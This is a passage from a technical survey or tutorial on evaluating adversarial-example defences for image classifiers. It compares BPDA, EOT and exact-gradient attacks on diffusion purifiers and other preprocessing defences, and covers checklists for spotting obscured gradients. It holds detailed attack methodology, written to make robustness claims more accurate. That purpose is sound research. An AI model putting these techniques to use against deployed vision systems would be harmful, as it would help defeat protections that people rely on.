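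The paper suggests several other causes but doesn't test them separately. One is the design of the imitating network, in which each output pixel depends only on input pixels up to 11 places away. If a crop keeps the central 180×180 pixels of a 224×224 image and stretches them back to full size, the top-left output pixel comes from the input pixel 22 rows down and 22 columns across. That is outside the network's range, so the network's derivative with respect to that input pixel is zero when the true derivative isn't, and any nonzero derivatives it gives are for the wrong input pixels.

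The networks' training images also differed from those they received during the attack. The networks learned from untouched photographs, but an operation in the middle of the series receives an image that earlier operations have blurred, recoloured or cropped. Phan and colleagues had avoided a similar problem by further training their imitation of a camera's processor on perturbed versions of the images they planned to attack.

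Finally, errors accumulate because the backward pass goes through ten stand-ins in a row, and one bad derivative can make the whole product inaccurate. If each stand-in alone left the gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the correct direction, and the errors were unrelated, all ten together would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11.

The identity may have done better than the learned network because its gradient is exactly right for added noise that doesn't depend on the image and usually has the right sign for operations that keep each pixel in place, though it's just as wrong for a crop. Ten identities in a row are also still the identity, so the backward pass doesn't add errors of its own at each stage.

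### An exact gradient in a weak attack

Exact derivatives don't guarantee a strong attack. The same team built a new defence using only differentiable operations and searched automatically for its most robust settings. Without an attack, the defended model classified 89% of Imagenette images correctly. A standard EOT attack with exact derivatives reduced its accuracy to 70.8%, and AutoAttack with EOT reduced it to 85.5%. The team's own attack, which used a different loss and optimiser, reduced it to 6.3%.

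Much of the improvement came from a small change: using one order of operations for all the random runs averaged within a step, then drawing a new order for the next step. The standard attack draws a new order for every run. The change lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%. It biased the gradient at each step, because the gradient reflected only one order, but it also made the gradient less noisy. The bias changed from step to step, so it could partly cancel over the whole attack.

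### Exact gradients through a diffusion purifier

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image x, the defence first mixes it with noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so a larger t means more noise. The network then removes the noise step by step, which is meant to remove the adversarial change too. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses 100 noise steps and 100 denoising steps for CIFAR-10 images.

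Each of the 100 denoising steps runs a large network. An exact backward pass multiplies by the steps' transposed Jacobians in reverse order, so ordinary automatic differentiation has to keep the internal values of all 100 runs in memory. Evaluators have four main ways to deal with this.

**The identity approximation.** The attack skips the purifier on the backward pass, so it needs none of the purifier's internal values.

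Nie and colleagues treated denoising as a differential equation, in which the image changes continuously over time. The adjoint method finds the derivative by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. It recomputes the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. But a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the recomputed images can drift from the ones the purifier produced, which introduces errors into the derivative.

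With a shorter surrogate process, the attacker differentiates exactly through a purifier that removes the same amount of noise as the original, but in a few large steps. The surrogate usually uses DDIM, a denoising method that adds no new randomness and can skip steps.

Checkpointing stores only the image between denoising steps. The backward pass then reruns the steps one at a time, each from its stored image and with the same random noise, to recover the network's internal values. This gives the exact gradient but requires running the network forward twice.

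*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a short denoising process can replace a long one. With DDIM purification, the system correctly classified 93.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images after 100 denoising steps and 91.8% after one. Its accuracy under attack was about 41% in both cases. With DDPM, the older method that adds fresh noise at each step, shortening the process reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 18%.

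### DiffPure under five attacks

Li and colleagues also collected results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared BPDA, the original test by Nie and colleagues, and two tests from 2023, one by Huanran Chen and colleagues and the other by Lee and Kim, who used a shorter surrogate process. Li and colleagues' own attack used checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step.

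| Attack | Backward pass | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Approximate | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 71.3% |
| Huanran Chen and colleagues | Exact | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter surrogate process | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.8% |

Doubling the number of steps or random runs in the last attack changed the result by less than half a point, which suggests that the attack had reached its limit.

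The attacks differ in more than their gradients, so the table is not a ranking of the four methods. For example, Lee and Kim's surrogate process did slightly better than one of the attacks with exact gradients, probably because of other settings. The first and last rows are more comparable. Both list a clean accuracy of 90.49%, so Li and colleagues probably ran both attacks on the same model. The gap between them is almost 36 points, although some of it could come from the number of steps or random runs.

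Exact gradients take a lot of computation. The strongest attack computes 4,000 gradients per image, each through 100 denoising steps, so it runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image, not counting the backward pass. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that an attack with the same settings on 1,024 photographs of 224×224 pixels took about seven days on eight graphics cards, or about 80 minutes of one card's time per photograph.

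### What lowered the first reported figures

Liu and colleagues re-evaluated DiffPure and GDMP, another diffusion purifier from 2022. GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input image. They used checkpointed exact gradients, 20 PGD steps and 10 random runs per step on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, again with a budget of 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy fell from a reported 70.64% to 55.96%, and GDMP's from 90.10% to 40.97%.

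DiffPure's first figure came from AutoAttack with gradients computed by the adjoint method. Liu and colleagues cite the original GDMP paper as an example of evaluations that bypass the diffusion process on the backward pass. They don't say whether the attack that produced the 90.10% figure still ran the purifier forward, as BPDA would, or attacked the classifier alone. GDMP's clean accuracy in their tests was 91.8%, so an attack that leaves 90.10% has hardly any effect.

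Liu and colleagues also ran their attack with a single random run per step, which helps to separate the gradient from the averaging:

| Evaluation | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| First reported figure | 70.64% | 90.10% |
| Exact gradients, one run per step | 69.04% | 53.13% |
| Exact gradients, ten runs per step | 55.96% | 40.97% |

For GDMP, exact gradients without averaging account for 37 of the 49 points, so the original backward pass was probably the main problem. For DiffPure, they account for less than 2 of the 15 points, and averaging over random runs accounts for the rest.

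AutoAttack takes many more steps than this 20-step attack, so the two differ in strength as well as in their gradients. Their results therefore don't show that the adjoint method was nearly as good as the exact gradient. In a closer comparison, Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version for random defences themselves, presumably with their exact gradients, and it left DiffPure at 62.11%, about 8 points below the first figure.

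A flaw in AutoAttack's code explains most of the remaining difference. The program counted an image as a success after one misclassification. A randomised defence sometimes errs by chance, so the program could keep an image that the defence would usually classify correctly. Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. With this change, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 56.25%, almost the same as under their PGD attack. Across three diffusion purifiers, the correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points.

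Longer attacks showed that the 55.96% and 40.97% were still too high. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure to 48.93%, within about 3 points of what Li and colleagues got separately with the same settings. Li and colleagues reduced GDMP to 22.07% with the same attack, although they used a larger classifier.

### Exact for which noise?

A random purifier has a different exact gradient for each draw of the noise. EOT averages these gradients, and the average can point away from the best direction for the draw used when the attack is evaluated.

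Liu and colleagues measured this by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. They tested a DiffPure-style purifier with a smaller network, which kept 47.3% accuracy against the usual attack. Accuracy fell only to 45.4% when the attacker knew the noise added at the start, but to 35.3% when the attacker knew the noise added during denoising, and to 16.8% when the attacker knew both.

So nearly two-thirds of the images that survived the usual attack survived only because the attacker couldn't predict the noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and are rather poor at removing adversarial changes. The 47.3% is still a fair result in the usual white-box setting, where the attacker doesn't know the random draws. A better gradient for each draw wouldn't remove the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

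### Attacks on a hidden purifier

The July 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues includes a black-box version of the comparison. The attacker knows the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but not the purifier in front of it, and can't send any queries. The attack runs on a surrogate purifier, which uses DDIM to remove noise in three steps. Wang and colleagues then tested the adversarial images on eight other purifiers: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success.

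The table below shows success rates for four of the attacks. The first ignores purification, and the other three use the surrogate purifier. The last column gives the share of images that each system misclassified without any attack.

| Hidden purifier | Classifier only | BPDA with EOT | Exact through surrogate, no EOT | Exact through surrogate, with EOT | Errors without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
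| None | 100% | 88.8% | 69.0% | 87.6% | 0% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 86.6% | 94.2% | 13.0% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 11.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 54.2% | 67.4% | 82.2% | 10.6% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 49.0% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 64.2% | 80.8% | 7.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 44.2% | 58.0% | 4.6% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 22.6% | 50.6% | 69.6% | 4.4% |
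| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 2.2% |

Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 52.1% for BPDA with EOT and 80.4% for exact differentiation through the surrogate with EOT, an attack they call PGDTransfer. These averages include the undefended classifier, and for the eight purifiers alone they are 47.6% and 79.5%.

Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so the error column should be all zeros, but it isn't. If the column describes the same images, part of each success rate comes from mistakes the systems make without an attack. The comparison between BPDA and PGDTransfer would still hold, since these mistakes would raise both success rates equally, but the classifier-only attack would have had almost no effect on DiffPure.

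### Checking what else differed

In Wang and colleagues' description, BPDA and PGDTransfer differ only in the backward pass. They list the same surrogate purifier, classifier and budget for both, with 40 steps of 1/255 and five random runs per step. BPDA treated the surrogate purifier as the identity, while PGDTransfer differentiated through it. BPDA was barely faster, at 2.2 minutes per image compared with 2.3 for PGDTransfer, because the surrogate was short enough to differentiate quickly.

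Averaging doesn't explain the gap either. Exact differentiation without EOT succeeded against DiffPure 49% of the time, about three times as often as BPDA averaged over five runs per step.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by how much each purifier alters a clean image. The identity is a reasonable approximation for filters and JPEG compression, which return something close to the input, but not for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes. This explanation is plausible for an attack that runs the purifier in question, but the vᵀJv condition shows that a small change to the image doesn't by itself guarantee a useful derivative.

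That explanation fits this experiment less well, because the attacker never ran or approximated the hidden purifiers. In every row of the table, BPDA used the identity in place of the same DDIM surrogate, and the same finished images were sent to every target. The differences between rows therefore reflect how well the attack survived each defence, rather than how closely the identity matched that defence. A filter probably lets through much of an attack that already fools the undefended classifier 89% of the time, while DiffPure removes more of it. SSNI is also a diffusion purifier, yet the BPDA images fooled it four times as often as they fooled DiffPure.

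The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, for this surrogate, the exact derivative produced images that survived purification much better than BPDA's did. Since Wang and colleagues don't report how often each attack fooled the surrogate itself, it's unclear whether BPDA failed to fool the surrogate or fooled it with images that didn't transfer.

The identity approximation might work better than these figures suggest if the attacker could run the hidden purifier forward at every step, as BPDA originally requires.

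### The choice of surrogate purifier

An exact gradient through a purifier unlike the defence can work less well than an approximate gradient through a similar one. When Wang and colleagues differentiated exactly through a mean filter, the attack succeeded every time against the Gaussian filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. BPDA with the diffusion surrogate succeeded 15.8% of the time against DiffPure.

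The surrogate didn't need many denoising steps. PGDTransfer succeeded against DiffPure 57.6% of the time with one step, 63.6% with three and 64.0% with five. The five-step version took more than four times as long per image as the three-step one because it no longer fitted into memory efficiently.

The attacker had an advantage because the surrogate resembled the targets. The surrogate and four of the five diffusion purifiers used the same noise setting of 150 steps, and all the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely. If a service also hid its classifier, the attack would have to transfer between classifiers, and plain PGD at the same budget rarely did.

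Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to weaknesses that purifiers share. To look for them, they added random noise to images and labelled each pixel value by whether the purifier's output there barely changed, changed consistently in one direction, or varied with the noise. The maps of these labels had positive cosine similarity for every pair of purifiers. But maps can be similar just because one label is common. If two unrelated maps each had −1 at 80% of positions and +1 at the rest, their expected similarity would still be 0.36. The maps also don't record which way a pixel should change to fool the classifier, so they offer only limited support for the explanation.

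Wang and colleagues' transfer results cast doubt on some reassuring black-box tests of purifiers. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 91.5% under a transfer attack and stayed at 92% or higher under three query attacks. But Li and colleagues built the transfer examples on the undefended classifier. Against DiffPure on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues got 6.0% success with that approach and 63.6% after adding a surrogate purifier. Li and colleagues' transfer result therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know or guess that a purifier is present.

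### Reading the figures in recent defence papers

A defence's accuracy under BPDA is an upper limit on its accuracy under the best attack within the budget. For diffusion purifiers, that limit can be very loose. DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA in the test by Li and colleagues, but about 46% under exact gradients. A new purifier that keeps 80% under BPDA has therefore done no better than DiffPure. Comparing its 80% with DiffPure's 46% would make it look better only because it faced a weaker attack.

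Comparing two defences can be misleading even when both are attacked with BPDA. The differentiable version of BaRT looked 13 points more robust than the full version when the attack used learned stand-ins, but the two were within a point of each other when it used exact derivatives wherever possible. The 13-point gap may have arisen because removing a few operations made the others more common, including crop, which the stand-in approximated badly. Crop's chance of being among the ten operations rose from about 40% to 48%.

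ADBM, a purifier that Li and colleagues published at a 2025 conference, trains its diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones, whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns only to remove noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy under the 200-step attack with exact gradients, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same shortened denoising. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 2 points. The 5.5-point improvement looks real, but it is less than a sixth of the gap between BPDA and exact gradients on DiffPure.

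Liu and colleagues likewise trained purifiers on adversarial changes. Their method raised DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% under the 20-step attack and from 48.9% to 55.8% under the 200-step attack, so the gain did not shrink under the stronger attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the longer attack lowered the standard purifier's accuracy from 46.9% to 35.3%, and the new training raised accuracy under that attack by only half a point, or about five of the 1,024 images.

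Wang and colleagues included two purifiers from 2025, SSNI and DCDefense, among the hidden targets in their tests. BPDA with EOT succeeded against DCDefense 22.6% of the time, which would make the defence look fairly robust, but PGDTransfer succeeded 69.6% of the time. Against SSNI, the rates were 64.0% and 91.2%, respectively. Neither attack had access to the real purifier, so even the higher rates may understate what an attacker with its exact gradients could achieve.

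## Telling a bad gradient from a robust model

The comparisons on BaRT and the diffusion purifiers needed full access to each defence. When a stage is hidden, an evaluator usually has only the approximate result. If BPDA leaves a system with 80% accuracy, there may be few adversarial examples within the budget, or there may be more that PGD missed because of the stand-in's derivative. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a system is vulnerable, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

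### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing because of its gradients.

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. With full access, the iterative attack should do better because it can correct its course. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck where the loss stops rising.

2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this should not happen. It did in Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, which trains networks with random weights to depend evenly on all pixels. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, one version kept 94.0% accuracy under PGD but only 54.3% on ready-made adversarial images from a public collection. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may be obscuring its gradients.

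3. An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. With a budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can already turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all one label, which is right for only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. Its designers cited the falling accuracy as evidence of real robustness. With a budget of 0.031, a better attack reduced accuracy to under 5%, compared with the 57% they had reported.

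4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. The suggested test tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A random system can cause a false alarm. In one defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested, a few thousand random trials per image cut accuracy on MNIST to below 50%, mainly because the defence misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

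5. A larger budget doesn't increase success. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a good attack should do better with more room. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network of Bender and colleagues kept 73.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07. Over the same range, an adversarially trained network with random weights fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

Bender and colleagues found that white-box attacks beat black-box attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks, so they concluded that these networks had no gradient problem. They didn't treat the flat result as a warning. An evaluator who checks only one or two of the signs can easily miss the others.

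A flat result can also simply mean that the attack's steps are too small to use the whole budget. An attack that takes 40 steps of 0.001, as in the main CIFAR-10 test of Bender and colleagues, can move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its starting value, however large the budget. But that limit wouldn't explain why accuracy hardly changed between budgets of 0.015 and 0.035, which are both below 0.04.

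With query access alone, an evaluator can still sample random points, raise the perturbation limit, and remove the limit entirely. These tests need only labels, although sampling 100,000 random points per image takes many queries. The evaluator can also compare one-step and multi-step attacks if a stand-in supplies the gradient, but the result describes the stand-in's gradient, not the system's own. Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is impossible without the weights. The nearest equivalent is to compare BPDA with an attack that uses no gradient.

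### A defence that passes all five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of gradient obfuscation might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence's robustness was real.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a 2019 defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns its strength during training. PNI's designers had reported that it passed all five tests. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with and without PNI, then attacked them using PGD with ten steps and five restarts. They repeated the attack on the PNI networks using EOT, with 25 random runs per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a transformer.

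| Network and budget | Accuracy without PNI | With PNI, ordinary PGD | With PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

For ResNet-50 at 4/255, PNI seemed to raise robust accuracy by almost 10 points but actually lowered it by more than 6. One likely reason is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in adversarial training, as happened with thermometer encoding.

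Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that PNI passes the tests and didn't rerun them on these ImageNet networks. The result is still plausible because the tests mostly compare attacks with one another. Noise can make a gradient less accurate without making it useless. PGD would then still beat a single step, random search and a transfer attack, and would still improve with a larger budget, even though it was much weaker than it should be. A stand-in with a moderately wrong derivative could pass the tests in the same way.

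Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but caution that the longer list may also miss cases. EOT wouldn't reveal a bad stand-in for a stage with no randomness.

### Checking the gradient against the system

An evaluator who receives scores can test the approximate gradient directly. If Ĝ is that gradient and δ a small change to the image, the two quantities to compare are

$$\text{predicted change} = \hat G\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{observed change} = L(x+\delta)-L(x)$$

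Measuring the observed change takes two queries to the real system. In the earlier rounding example, the identity approximation predicted too small a rise but got the sign right, which is enough for PGD. For the stage that also inverted the image, it predicted a rise of 0.175, but the loss fell by 0.5625.

A single comparison is weak evidence, because a value may happen to be close to a rounding threshold. The evaluator should repeat the check on many images, at several points along the attack, and with step sizes ranging from one pixel level to the whole budget. If the stage is random, the evaluator should average both losses over many runs.

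| Typical result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The loss rises about as predicted | The direction is good, so the search may be too short or the system may resist |
| The loss rises much less than predicted | Part of each step is wasted, or the stand-in's slopes are too large |
| The loss doesn't change | The stage discards the change, or the step is too short to cause a jump |
| The loss falls even for short steps | The stand-in points the wrong way |
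| The prediction holds only for tiny steps | The gradient describes too small a region |

The size of the predicted change depends on the stand-in's scale, which PGD ignores. P-RGF divides the observed slope along Ĝ by an estimate of the true gradient's length to get the cosine between Ĝ and the true gradient, which doesn't depend on that scale.

Even an exact gradient can fail this check. Tramèr and colleagues studied k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept. When they plotted the loss along one direction, they found flat stretches separated by jumps, even though they changed the image by at most 0.1%. The gradient gave the slope of one flat stretch but no information about the jumps.

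They therefore averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

### Varying the attack

Running an attack with more steps, larger steps or restarts can show whether the original search was too short. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. The designers had tested this defense with ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, and further steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image brought accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, eventually brought it to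 0%.

When extra steps stop helping, the search has converged. It may have converged in the wrong place, however, if the derivative is consistently wrong.

Repeating the attack with a different stand-in tests whether a poor gradient caused it to fail. If the model's accuracy under attack differs greatly between the identity and a learned stand-in, with all other settings the same, at least one of the derivatives is poor, and the higher accuracy is not a measure of robustness. Similar accuracies are only weak evidence that both derivatives are good. For example, attacks using two stand-ins that both ignore how a stage moves pixels would fail on the same images.

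A gradient-free attack such as Square doesn't share the stand-in's errors. If it succeeds where BPDA fails, adversarial examples exist and BPDA failed to find them. If it fails too, the reason may be a low query limit or randomness in the system. Transfer attacks are a poor substitute. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

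### Two retina-like models

BPDA can also produce weaker attacks than the exact gradient, as in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* by Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020). They tested two ways of making a classifier see more like a primate. The "retinal" model samples an image densely around one point and sparsely towards the edges. The "cortical" model takes crops of several sizes around a point and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. Both processes are differentiable, so PGD could use exact gradients.

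Reddy and colleagues also tried BPDA, substituting the identity for the retinal sampling and for one transformation in the cortical model. On a photograph of a panda with a budget of 0.005, PGD fooled each model in five steps. BPDA had not fooled the cortical model after 60 steps or the retinal one after 120. On a photograph of a frog with a budget of 0.01, PGD fooled the cortical model in five steps, while BPDA had not fooled it after 300.

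Ordinary PGD beat BPDA in every comparison, and Reddy and colleagues took this as a sign that the models weren't obscuring their gradients. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two images. BPDA also used the identity to approximate retinal sampling, which is a poor approximation because the sampling moves pixels. BPDA would therefore probably lose to PGD even if the exact gradient were partly obscured. A win for BPDA would have been more informative, since it would have revealed a problem with the exact gradient.

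The same test shows the risk of having only BPDA. An evaluator would have seen 120 unsuccessful steps on the panda and might have called the retinal model robust, although an adversarial example was five steps away. BPDA did succeed at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to erase the picture.

Their comparison with the label-only attack of Brendel and colleagues has a similar weakness. It used one image and ran the label-only attack for 1,000 iterations. PGD found a much smaller change in five steps, but Tramèr and colleagues note that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

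### When BPDA is the wrong tool

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need an approximation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that compresses an image by keeping only its strongest wave patterns and then reconstructs it. Every operation was differentiable, so they rewrote the defence in a library that computes derivatives and attacked it directly. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended model.

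The defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 had numerically unstable gradients because its code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations instead of approximating their derivatives, and also changed the loss.

BPDA is also unsuitable for functions that are far from differentiable. One detector rejects an image if its classification changes under random noise or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change its label. Its designers tested the detector by applying BPDA to a loss with four terms, two of which contained a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA works only when the loss is already almost differentiable.

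Their own attack avoided the problem by first making an adversarial example that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searching the line between that image and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the images.

ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, was harder to diagnose. BPDA with the identity left one version with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and averaging 40 random runs per step reduced this to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether the output resembled the original image, and found that it instead looked almost the same as the image with the pixels missing. But when they used the exact derivative for the deletion and the identity only for the reconstruction, the attack got slightly worse.

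So they attacked the classifier without any preprocessing and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat robust. Most of the remaining 15% therefore probably came from the classifier, and a better stand-in would have helped the attack little.

### Reading a set of results

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier behind a hidden purifier, using 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255 for every attack. All the figures in this table are invented.

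| Attack | Robust accuracy | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | The system misclassifies 8% of images without an attack |
| BPDA with the identity, 100 steps | 58% | True robust accuracy is at most 58% |
| BPDA with the identity, 1,000 steps | 57% | More steps are unlikely to help this attack |
| BPDA with a learned stand-in, 100 steps | 41% | True robust accuracy is at most 41%, and the identity missed many examples |
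| Gradient-free, 5,000 queries | 49% | The identity result is too high, even without the learned stand-in as evidence |
| Strongest attack on each image | 33% | True robust accuracy is at most 33% |

The last row counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. The attack using the learned stand-in missed some adversarial examples, since the other attacks fooled the system on 80 of the 410 images that survived it. Beating the gradient-free attack overall therefore doesn't show that the stand-in's derivative was sound.

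If the last row had been 40%, the attacks would have failed on almost the same images. That would be better evidence of robustness, though not proof.

When the system is random, keeping the strongest result can overstate an attack's success, because it counts the kind of chance errors that misled AutoAttack. With a 5% error rate, 20 attempts on an image will produce at least one error 64% of the time. The evaluator should first choose the strongest attack for each image, then measure its success on fresh random runs.

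A report should give the accuracy under each attack as well as the combined figure. For each attack, it should state which function was used in the forward pass, which supplied the derivative, and how many steps, restarts, random runs and queries were used. It should also show how accuracy changes with the budget. Tramèr and colleagues recommend devoting the main results to attacks designed for the defence and putting standard attacks in an appendix. AutoAttack, for example, only partially succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.
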